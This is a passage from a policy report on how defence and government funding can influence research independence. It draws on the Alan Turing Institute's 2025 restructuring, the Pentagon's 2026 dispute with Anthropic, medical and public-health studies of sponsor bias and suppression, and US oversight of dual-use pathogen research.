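The letter does not seem to account for all 78 lost projects, because Girolami was already planning to drop 82 of the 104 projects in April 2025, three months before Kyle wrote. The job cuts had also started earlier, and staff had lost confidence in the leadership well before Kyle asked for a new team. Innes might have left in 2025 even if Kyle had never written.

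The letter's effect is clearer in what the institute did with the money it still had. Before July 2025, defence and national security was one of its three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment. Afterwards the institute agreed in writing to do more defence and security work, set up a group with officials, hired a military adviser and launched a security mission. The institute moved in this direction within weeks of a specific request from its funder, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a contract clause that nobody has used.

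Policy research may have lost more than health and environmental science did. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) describes a staff meeting after Innes resigned, at which Gurr and other leaders allegedly said that digital society and policy didn't interest ministers. If the account is accurate, the leaders were choosing topics partly by guessing what the government would like. Two professors who had long run a successful programme on AI in the public sector had already left in July, though the reports don't give their reasons.

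Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, wanted the institute to give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use and regulation of AI. He did not object to some defence work, but thought making it almost the whole programme would pervert the institute's original purpose. He also accused the government of using defence as cover for a broader institutional failure. His argument matters for AI safety because advice on regulation is useful mainly when it can go against what the government wants.

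In response, the government's technology department told Times Higher Education that the institute relied heavily on public funding, so it was "fair that we have some kind of input". This is a reasonable position on the broad purpose of a national institute. Voters can remove a government that sets bad priorities, but not a charity's trustees, and the 2024 panel had given ministers good reason to doubt that the institute was well managed. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went much further than Kyle and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

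But poor governance is a reason to improve governance, and it doesn't explain why the research should move to defence. The argument from public funding is also weaker when applied to the executive team, because trustees normally choose executives. The institute had secured its five-year grant only the year before, and a review in 2026 would come less than halfway through it. Midterm reviews are normal, but a five-year grant gives much less security if the conditions can change in the second year.

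The government influenced the institute's research agenda and possibly who led the institute. There is no public evidence that it altered or blocked any of the institute's findings.

### Could the institute have refused?

The exit-capacity rule gives a rough test of the staff's claim that losing the grant could destroy the institute. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that the institute spent £58.1 million in the year to March 2025. Government grants brought in £24.2 million that year and government contracts another £12.9 million, together about three-quarters of its income. If the institute needed 12 months to replace the lost income, the sums would be as follows.

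| Money lost | Share of spending | Reserves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Core grant (£20 million a year) | 34% | 4.1 months |
| All government grants (£24.2 million) | 42% | 5.0 months |
| All government grants and contracts (£37.1 million) | 64% | 7.7 months |

The last row exaggerates somewhat, because an institute that loses a contract no longer has to pay for the work.

The reserves are harder to establish. CharityLens' *The Alan Turing Institute*, a page on a charity data site, estimates them at 8.7 months of spending, using figures that match the year to March 2024. The following year, the institute spent about £9.2 million more than it received. If reserves covered the whole shortfall, about six months of spending remained in them when Kyle wrote.

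On these figures, the institute could have survived a year without the core grant, but not a year without any government money. If it had lost the core grant and kept overspending by £9.2 million a year, the overspending would have taken another 1.9 months of reserves, leaving almost nothing. The estimate may also include money that donors restricted to particular projects.

Staff were therefore right that the institute was vulnerable, although collapse wasn't certain, especially as it was already cutting costs. Refusing would have been a serious gamble for the trustees, and they would have had to justify it to more than 400 employees, about 50 of whom were already at risk of redundancy.

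The institute was also becoming more dependent on government customers. Its income from government contracts rose from £2.7 million in the year to March 2022 to £12.9 million three years later, while its government grants fell by almost a third. The accounts don't show how much of the contract money came from defence. But a contract usually gives the funder more control than a grant does, so the institute had less freedom than the total alone would suggest.

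### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The rule fails when a government can threaten more than its own payments. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is the clearest example.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, under the flexible "other transaction" authority. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree.

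Losing the agreement would hardly have hurt Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported that month. But Hegseth also threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which can keep a company's products out of defence contractors' work as well as the Pentagon's own systems. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon formally issued in early March.

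The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces lawfully use a tool, and that a supplier willing to restrict its product could let soldiers down during an operation. It also said it had no intention of using the models for either purpose. Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It regarded the designation as punishment for its views, and pointed out that the government had previously kept such measures for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

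A military can reasonably refuse a contract whose terms it dislikes, and so can a company that considers the terms dangerous. The designation is harder to defend, because the Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from someone else.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order, after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case.

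In this procurement dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use a product with fewer restrictions. It wasn't asking Anthropic to change its safety research or hide a result. The case is therefore evidence of how much leverage a defence department can find when its own money isn't enough, but it isn't evidence that defence funding compromises the independence of research.

### Why the threats had different results

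The Turing Institute agreed to most of what the government asked, while Anthropic refused and went to court. The obvious explanation is that the government provided about three-quarters of the institute's income, while the Pentagon provided a tiny part of Anthropic's. JASON, the scientists' group that rejected DARPA's candidates in 2002, was closer to the institute in how much it depended on its funder, but it found another government sponsor within months. For a small body, being able to replace a funder quickly (a short *T*) can matter as much as getting only a small share of its income from that funder (a small *s*).

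The two organisations also viewed the request differently. Anthropic's leaders thought the Pentagon's terms were dangerous. Gurr and Innes described defence work as their "duty" at a time of national need, and the institute had worked on security for years. They may have agreed with much of the letter, in which case the threat achieved less than it seems to have. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the institute acted from agreement and how far from pressure.

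The law also helped Anthropic more than it would help most recipients of research money. A supply-chain designation is a formal act under a statute, so a company can ask a judge whether the government followed the rules. But a minister who hints that a grant may not continue usually hasn't decided anything yet, so a charity's trustees would have trouble identifying what to challenge. A charity also seldom has a legal right to its next grant.

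An AI safety body is more likely to face the kind of pressure the institute did, because few such bodies have other income on Anthropic's scale and most depend on a handful of funders who know it. A body that belongs to a university could also face the wider kind of threat. The Pentagon made such a threat in August 2026, when it put 30 institutions' eligibility for federal research money at risk over their foreign ties. In that case, the safety group's own share of defence funding would be the wrong number to put into the rule, because the university would consider everything it stood to lose. The safety group might have little say in the decision.

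These cases are public because someone disclosed a letter or refused openly. A funder can make the same threat in a phone call, and a director who gives in has little reason to mention it. The known cases therefore can't show how often funders make such threats. They probably also make refusal look more common than it is, since an organisation that refuses is more likely to make the news.

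## Does the source of funding change what researchers study, find and publish?

The disputes over JASON and the Turing Institute show what a funder can do, but they are too few to establish how often funders influence research. Studies that compare many projects or survey many researchers give a better idea. Funding could affect which questions researchers choose, what results and conclusions they reach, and whether they publish them. There is decent evidence on all three, though almost none of it comes from AI safety.

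### The choice of questions

Widder and colleagues searched 7,187 Pentagon documents from a public US government database of 46,175 funding calls, 9,292 of them from the Pentagon. They kept only the PDFs. They describe their close reading of a selection as "indicative", so the paper can't show what share of basic research calls had a military purpose.

The examples show that the purpose of research can change while the science stays much the same. In 2016 one basic research fellowship included work on brain-machine interfaces to help soldiers recover from brain injuries. In later years the purpose of the interfaces was to connect soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist with the right skills could have applied under either description.

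Researchers also influence what the military funds. New techniques tend to appear in its funding calls soon after they become prominent in academic research, so part of the match between military priorities and university work may come from the military following the researchers. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment". To find out whether the calls changed what researchers studied, someone would have to compare the grant winners' work with what they would otherwise have done.

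In health research, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how companies affect the choice of topics. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities it can sell. Another seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which included strategies for reshaping whole fields of research. The other ten asked researchers about their experience. Those researchers disagreed about how far industry should shape research, and their views tended to match whether they accepted its money, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

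In food research, about 40% of the company-sponsored projects in one study dealt with physical activity and only 10% with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise does affect health, and each project may have been sound, but someone who read only this research would learn a lot about exercise and little about what the sponsors sold. A defence funder could have a similar effect on AI safety research by paying for excellent work on making military systems reliable and none on whether the military should use them.

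These comparisons can't separate a sponsor's influence from its choice of whom to fund. A company may pay researchers who already care about exercise. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that other studies have found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial ties, but it also warns that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own work. Interviews could therefore miss some of the effect.

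### A natural experiment with flagged words

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. In early 2025, news reports revealed that US agencies were screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The study uses 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026 to compare American universities that got an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with universities that depended on it less.

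Many of the flagged words are ambiguous in economics, where "equity" often means shares in a company. The researchers therefore used a language model to identify papers whose abstracts used a flagged word in discussing gender, race or the environment. After 2024, the share of such papers fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others, or by 2.7 points under a second method of comparison. Such papers made up about 11% of the whole sample, so the drop is roughly a quarter of the usual level (author's calculation).

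Only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged federal funding, so most of these economists had no federal grant to lose. Excluding the federally funded papers gave similar estimates. The researchers think self-censorship explains the decline better than cancelled grants do. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, so economists weren't just replacing sensitive words.

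The result isn't very secure. The 2.5-point estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), although the 2.7-point estimate meets it (p = 0.025). When the researchers classified each author by their own university instead of the whole team's, the drop was only 1.2 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

The defence department is among the largest federal funders of American academic research, but the study doesn't separate its money from the rest. The pressure also came from the White House and was widely publicised, whereas a military grant for AI safety would rarely come with a public list of unwelcome words. Still, the study makes it more plausible that researchers avoid topics a funder is known to dislike, even when the funder pays their university and not them. A safety group at Carnegie Mellon could avoid such topics even if it never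 applied for defence money.

### Results and conclusions

The best evidence on whether funding changes results comes from medicine, because many teams with different sponsors test similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical-evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The review includes nothing published after 2015, and the 2017 version was still the one on Cochrane's website in August 2026.

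The review reports risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Industry studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
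| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not given in the summary |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

Cochrane found that industry studies did not differ from other studies on most standard signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments or how many they lost track of. Industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only the usual points of method would therefore have missed whatever caused the difference in findings.

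One likely cause is the choice of comparison. In a 2006 overview of trials, also described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even a well-run trial of this kind cannot show whether a competitor's drug is better. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation, because a company will usually pay for an expensive trial only if it already has reason to expect success.

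AI evaluators make similar choices. A team might test a safeguard against attackers who have had an hour to prepare, when real attackers would have months. Even if the team reported every number honestly, the safeguard could look much stronger than it is. The agreement figure in the table is also worrying for buyers of AI systems, because a busy procurement officer is more likely to read the conclusions than the results.

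### What a defence funder wants to hear

The medical figures probably can't be used to estimate how biased defence-funded research would be. A drug company profits from a favourable trial, while patients bear most of the harm if the result is wrong. If defence-funded research were wrong, much of the harm would fall on the funder's own personnel. But an official whose career depends on a programme may want a favourable report now, and may have moved to another job by the time the system fails.

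A research agency could welcome bad news about a model if more research might fix the fault. Widder and colleagues found that many funding calls praise a technique and then identify one remaining difficulty that needs more research. For example, a 2021 call mentioned the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. An agency that thinks this way might even reward researchers for exaggerating faults, because the money would stop once they had solved the problem.

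Such an agency would find it hardest to accept the conclusion that the military shouldn't use the system at all. AI Forge's challenge on continual learning starts from the premise that the benefits already outweigh the risks, which leaves little room for that conclusion. The direction of any bias therefore probably depends on which office funds the research, though this is an inference from the offices' incentives and nobody has measured it.

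Defence funders are sometimes sceptical of fashionable technology. In 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticised deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, in its calls for basic research. One call mentioned the technique's "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. A researcher who wanted to expose its weaknesses could have found a sympathetic military funder in those years. From about 2020, the calls increasingly presented AI as inevitable, though they still acknowledged many of the same flaws.

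Military funding evidently didn't stop Sireesh Gururaja, one of Widder's co-authors, from publishing a strong attack on it. He thanks a military funder in the paper for partly supporting his work, though not this paper specifically. This one case doesn't show what would happen to someone who criticised the programme paying for their research. Such criticism may also be more common than public examples suggest, because critical reports written for a defence agency may be classified or internal.

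### What gets released

Public health researchers often work for government departments that have policies to defend, so they are a closer comparison for military-funded AI safety researchers than scientists funded by drug companies are. In August 2006, 302 public health academics at 17 Australian universities answered a survey about government suppression of research over the previous five and a half years. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008), by one of the two researchers who ran the survey, reports that suppression had affected the work of 64 respondents (21%).

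Respondents described 142 events. In two-thirds of these, the government softened the results or delayed or prohibited publication. The affected researchers believed that 48% of the cases happened because the work drew attention to failings in health services. Respondents said the agencies succeeded 87% of the time.

These accounts come from only one side, and an official might have described some of the same events as correcting a mistake. Only 46% of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to respond.

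In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked a narrower question in more countries. They found 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking or drug use, and asked one author of each about seven kinds of pressure from the funder. They received 104 responses. Of the 98 respondents who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one kind of pressure.

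That is 18% for a single trial, whereas the Australian survey covered several years of work. But the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what happened to those who didn't reply. The survey also missed any trial that a funder had blocked completely, because the researchers found respondents through published papers. The 18% could also be too high, because the most common complaint, from 9% of respondents, was that the funder had been reluctant to see unfavourable results published, and some of those funders may have objected without taking any action.

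The kind of funder may matter. Authors reported pressure in 28% of trials funded by government agencies with other duties, such as health departments, compared with 19% for agencies that only fund research, though the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the same pattern held in defence, a laboratory would be more likely to face pressure from an office that runs a weapons programme than from DARPA. No one with industry or philanthropic funding reported any pressure, but those groups were also too small to show that companies and charities don't apply it.

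Working for the government may threaten researchers' independence more than being funded by it. McCrabb and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in Canada, in which 24% of federal scientists said that someone had asked them in the previous five years to leave findings out of a report. Among Australian ecologists, 34% of those in government reported suppression, compared with 5% at universities. Much of this concerned internal communication and contact with the media, and less concerned scientific papers. Still, these figures are a reason to look closely at state AI institutes, whose researchers are government staff.

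Delaying the publication of research can do as much damage as banning it. A British inquiry led by Stephen Sedley, a former judge, found that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed findings about a minimum price for alcohol, and that Parliament had made an important decision on the policy without them. An AI evaluation published a month after the government had bought the model would likewise be of little use to Parliament.

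Some restrictions get into contracts without anybody insisting on them. *Suppression clauses in university health research* describes an Australian government contract that would have let the funder ban publication, close the project without notice or explanation, and own all of the intellectual property. The funder called this its standard contract, said the clauses were left over from an earlier template, and gave way on all three after long negotiations. The university would probably have signed the original version. The funder's concessions are encouraging for researchers who object, but the case suggests that many others have signed such clauses without noticing them.

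Holman proposed that a funder and a researcher decide at the start whether a project is for internal use or for the public. Otherwise the government can publish the findings it likes and withhold the rest. He was happy for agencies to comment on a draft for 30 to 60 days, which can improve a report and gives officials time to prepare a response.

Defence research would be harder to survey in this way. Defence funders sometimes have a good reason to keep a study secret, which health departments seldom have, so a count of withheld papers would mix legitimate secrecy with suppression. Researchers might also be unable to describe what they had withheld.

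### What studies of military money have measured

Economists who study military research funding have mostly asked whether it is productive. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened when the Pentagon cut its support for American universities by nearly two-thirds in the years up to the mid-1970s. Universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer new PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

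This is good evidence that military money paid for research that would otherwise not have happened, at least where the Pentagon was the dominant funder. It also shows who suffers when such a funder leaves. AI safety has more alternative sources of funding now than physics did then, so losing defence money might do less harm. The study didn't test whether the research was biased while the Pentagon was funding it.

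A second study is more relevant to who should choose the research questions. The US Air Force held two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. In one it specified what it wanted, and in the other it let companies propose their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues, in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Winning an open competition led to more defence contracts, more venture capital and more patents. Winning a specified competition had no effect on these, but it created lock-in by improving a company's chances of winning again.

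This evidence suggests that the Air Force got more from the companies it gave more freedom. If the same were true of AI safety, asking researchers for their own ideas, as AICRAFT does, might serve DARPA better than AI Forge's list of challenges. But a company that wants customers is very different from a university group that wants to understand neural networks. Contracts and patents are also poor measures of safety research.

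Government contracts don't necessarily make researchers more secretive. Belenzon and Cioaca (2022) matched $5.9 trillion in federal contracts to 4,520 listed American companies between 1980 and 2015, and found that research and development contracts led companies to publish more scientific papers. The data cover all federal agencies, so the result doesn't isolate the Pentagon's effect. A company could also publish more papers overall while withholding any that would embarrass the agency funding it.

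No published study appears to have tested whether defence money changes what AI safety researchers study, find or release. Testing directly for an effect on findings would take many evaluations. Suppose half of independently funded evaluations found a model safe enough to use, and defence money raised this share by as much as industry money does in medicine. Researchers would need about 210 evaluations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated for this report using the standard formula for comparing two proportions). AI Forge's budget might cover only about 26 projects, most of which wouldn't be evaluations of the same kind.

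Detecting an effect of funding would take fewer evaluations if pairs of teams with different funders tested the same models. The teams would have to choose their own methods, because a shared test plan would hide the kind of bias that the drug trials suggest. Developers would also have to give both teams in each pair equal access.

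## What does the funding of dual-use research in biology show?

Nobody has measured how defence money affects AI safety research, so the next best guide is a field where researchers have faced a similar problem for longer, and biology is probably the closest. Some experiments on viruses are dual-use research, which means their results could help to prevent a pandemic or to start one. Governments, including their military agencies, fund this work and attach conditions to the grants. Like AI evaluators, the researchers have to study a danger closely to defend against it, and what they learn can help an attacker.

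### The two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people, and until then scientists hadn't known whether it could adapt to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

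The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a civilian funder, paid for both studies. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, an article on the ethics of the work, both were subcontracts under an NIH award to a flu research centre at Mount Sinai School of Medicine.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises NIH and other agencies, reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. It worried that someone could use the details to make the virus, so in December it recommended that the papers give their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let a malicious reader repeat the experiments. The health department, which includes NIH, agreed and passed the advice to the authors and journals, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).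 Board members and others called the recommendation a first, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The recommendation wasn't binding, but both journals held the papers back.

The government meant to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. By March 2012 it still had no working way to do this, partly because of unresolved legal questions. Keeping the details from attackers would therefore also have kept them from many of the laboratories that watch for new flu strains.

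In February, a World Health Organization panel supported full publication, MDedge reported, and both authors revised their manuscripts. The board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its mind. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations described in the revised papers didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Secrecy might also have damaged cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's altered virus seemed as deadly as the original, and that surveillance was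 too slow to make much use of his findings.

The 18 experts on the board read the same manuscript, and a third of them disagreed with the others about what the virus could do. Outsiders couldn't fully check either side's view because the board had also heard a classified security briefing and seen unpublished data.

In April, NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the new advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Fouchier's funder had now agreed to publication, but he also needed permission from the Netherlands, where he worked. The Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him from resubmitting his paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. When *Science* published the paper, it devoted an issue to H5N1 and made it free to read, as the blog emptywheel reported.

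NIH followed the board's advice first to restrict research it had funded and later to release it. There is no sign that NIH used secrecy to protect itself, but the findings didn't embarrass it, so the case is only a weak test of whether a funder will act in good faith.

The board thought the review had come too late, because the dangerous virus already exists by the time a manuscript is ready. It wanted researchers and funders to identify such risks early in a project. The government launched a new policy like this the day before the board announced its reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. From then on, American policy relied more on grant conditions.

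### From lists of pathogens to a judgement of risk

In 2024 the United States combined its separate policies for dual-use research and for experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Reviewers looked at both the pathogen and the experiment to decide whether the new policy applied. *A Risky Review of Research* (Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz, 2024) explains that some pathogens were covered because they were on a list, and others because they were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease.

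Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the White House issued an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous "gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that make an organism more dangerous.

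The deadline passed in early September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the replacement policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The suspension, a stopgap that had lasted well over a year, still stayed in force until agencies had issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

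The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers any biological agent, whether or not it is on a list. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
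- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The funding rules depend on the category.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Work that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm | Allowed after a central review body has examined it |
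| Work in a "country of concern", or abroad with a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other potentially threatening work in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution |

The H5N1 experiments would presumably fall into the first row today, because both teams set out to make a dangerous virus spread in a new way.

A lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either of the first two categories. If it might, a university committee of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest helps weigh the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the work then sends a full assessment and a safety plan to the central body, which should respond within 90 days. Once the project is running, the committee checks it at least once a year. If the work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research,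 the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy contains comparatively little about publication. The safety plan may include limits on sharing information, and the government suggests that journals review risky manuscripts more strictly. The main controls apply before the experiment, as the board had wanted in 2012.

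Critics worry that the rules will prevent useful research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that they could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. A cautious university might also abandon a useful project because it can't tell how a reviewer will interpret "significant negative societal consequences", whereas it could easily check whether a pathogen was on a list.

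Much of the system still had to be built when the White House released the policy. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the central review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, while universities had until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

### When the agency that pays also judges the risk

Under the earlier rules, committees inside the funding agencies reviewed dangerous research. An agency's staff understand the project and can insist on changes before they release any money. But an agency that has already judged a project worth funding may be reluctant to conclude that it is too dangerous.

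NIH's funding of research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows the difficulty with a funder ruling on its own grants. Through a non-profit called EcoHealth Alliance, NIH supported work there on chimeric coronaviruses, which combine parts of different viruses. It decided that the work fell outside the government's 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. Senator Rand Paul later became one of the most prominent people to link this research to the origin of COVID-19. That link is disputed, and NIH may have interpreted the guidance correctly, but it had no outside decision to show its critics.

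The new central body is less independent of the funders than official descriptions suggest. Its official label is "independent third-party review body", and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promises "independent, top-down assessments". However, the funding agencies set the body up, its members include government officials, and its recommendations inform the agencies' decisions. The agencies also screen proposals first, so they influence which ones the body reviews in full.

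A single body serving all the agencies is still an improvement on separate committees, because no one funder controls it. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work isn't dangerous, which makes it harder for an agency and a researcher to overlook a risk together.

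The rules also allow a faster review of research that is "critical to national security". After consulting the president's science and national security advisers, the head of an agency can ask for the review to be completed within 30 days, a third of the usual time. A defence funder would have more reason than most to use this option, which would give reviewers less time to object.

### A separate board, and the case against it

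Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters want to take the final decision on funding high-risk research away from the funders. Their Risky Research Review Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, to decide whether a federal agency could fund a high-risk project and to set the minimum safeguards. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Sen. Rand Paul's office's *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025)), and it went onto the Senate's calendar that September, according to the tracking site CongressDocket.

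The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill. Heritage had earlier called for a commission of scientists and security experts "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests". A board like this could refuse a project without admitting that it had been wrong to fund it.

Koblentz and colleagues, who specialise in biosecurity and biosafety, opposed the 2024 version of the bill. They expected delays of up to 150 days, and objected that the board could review and veto any federally funded life sciences project, however harmless. Its conflict-of-interest rules would also have excluded scientists with experience of high-risk research, who are often best able to judge it.

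They also feared political pressure, because the bill gave two congressional committees access to the board's records and required the board to brief Congress at least quarterly. Researchers might then turn to private or foreign funders with little or no oversight, which could make the most dangerous work less safe.

These objections apply more to the bill's details than to the idea of a separate reviewer. A board with a narrower remit, stricter deadlines and some experienced virologists would avoid several of them. The political problem is harder, because someone has to appoint the board's members and fund it. A board for AI safety research would have the same problem, and would probably have to recruit many of its experts from groups that take money from AI companies or the government.

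### What the Pentagon asks of pathogen researchers

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction. Its 2024 research call, *Fundamental Research to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction*, offers grants of up to $1 million a year for work on subjects such as detecting, diagnosing and treating diseases that could threaten troops. DTRA expects to make about 30 awards each year.

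DTRA's publication terms are generous. The agency classes the work as fundamental research and follows the Pentagon's 2010 memo on such research, so only statutes, regulations and executive orders can restrict unclassified results. It also encourages researchers to attend at least one national conference a year and to present their results as soon as they have enough data. A university AI group would have good reason to ask for the same terms.

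DTRA keeps more control over the work itself. Researchers can't start work with a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of dangerous ones, until DTRA approves its use. They also attend an annual review of one to five days. A project can last five years, but DTRA may commit to funding only the first and decide later whether to fund the rest, which gives it some leverage over the team.

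DTRA also refuses to fund dual-use research of concern. The January 2026 version of its call defines this as experiments on select agents that could produce any of seven outcomes, which are almost identical to the seven in the later government-wide policy. So a military funder had already ruled out, at least on paper, much of what the White House barred all federal agencies from funding in July. But DTRA itself judges whether the proposals it receives meet the definition, as NIH did.

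The Pentagon's general grant rules require a US university that accepts a grant to allow military recruiters onto its campus and give them access to directory information about its students. If the university refuses, the government will stop payments on all of its Pentagon grants and cooperative agreements. Because these rules aren't specific to pathogen research, a defence grant to a university AI safety group would probably include the same condition.

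### Who benefits from a condition?

The ban on dual-use research of concern protects the public, and applicants can read the criteria before they apply. Its weakness is that it has no outside reviewer. DTRA's rules for research on human volunteers are better in this respect, because DTRA, an ethics board and an army office must all approve the work.

The recruiting clause uses grant money as leverage to help the Pentagon find recruits, and does nothing to protect people from the research. That may be a fair bargain between a university and its government, but the university should count it as part of what it gives in return for the grant.

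Some conditions are harder to classify. The ban on funding research in countries of concern may keep dangerous knowledge from hostile governments. But it depends on where the work is done, so it would stop a harmless study of soil bacteria as well as a dangerous one on flu. A safety policy can therefore also serve foreign-policy goals that have little to do with how dangerous a particular experiment is.

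The hypothetical agency's request to see findings early would also resemble the better biology rules if the agency could ask only for the removal of working instructions for an attack and an outside expert settled disputes, but not if the agency could remove whatever it liked.

### Where AI differs from biology

Biology has lists of hazardous pathogens, but there is no agreed list of hazardous AI safety findings. This difference has shrunk because the American government has moved from lists to a risk-based approach (Cobb, 2026, in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). But biologists still have seven defined outcomes, and can test some of them directly, for example by checking whether a virus spreads between ferrets.

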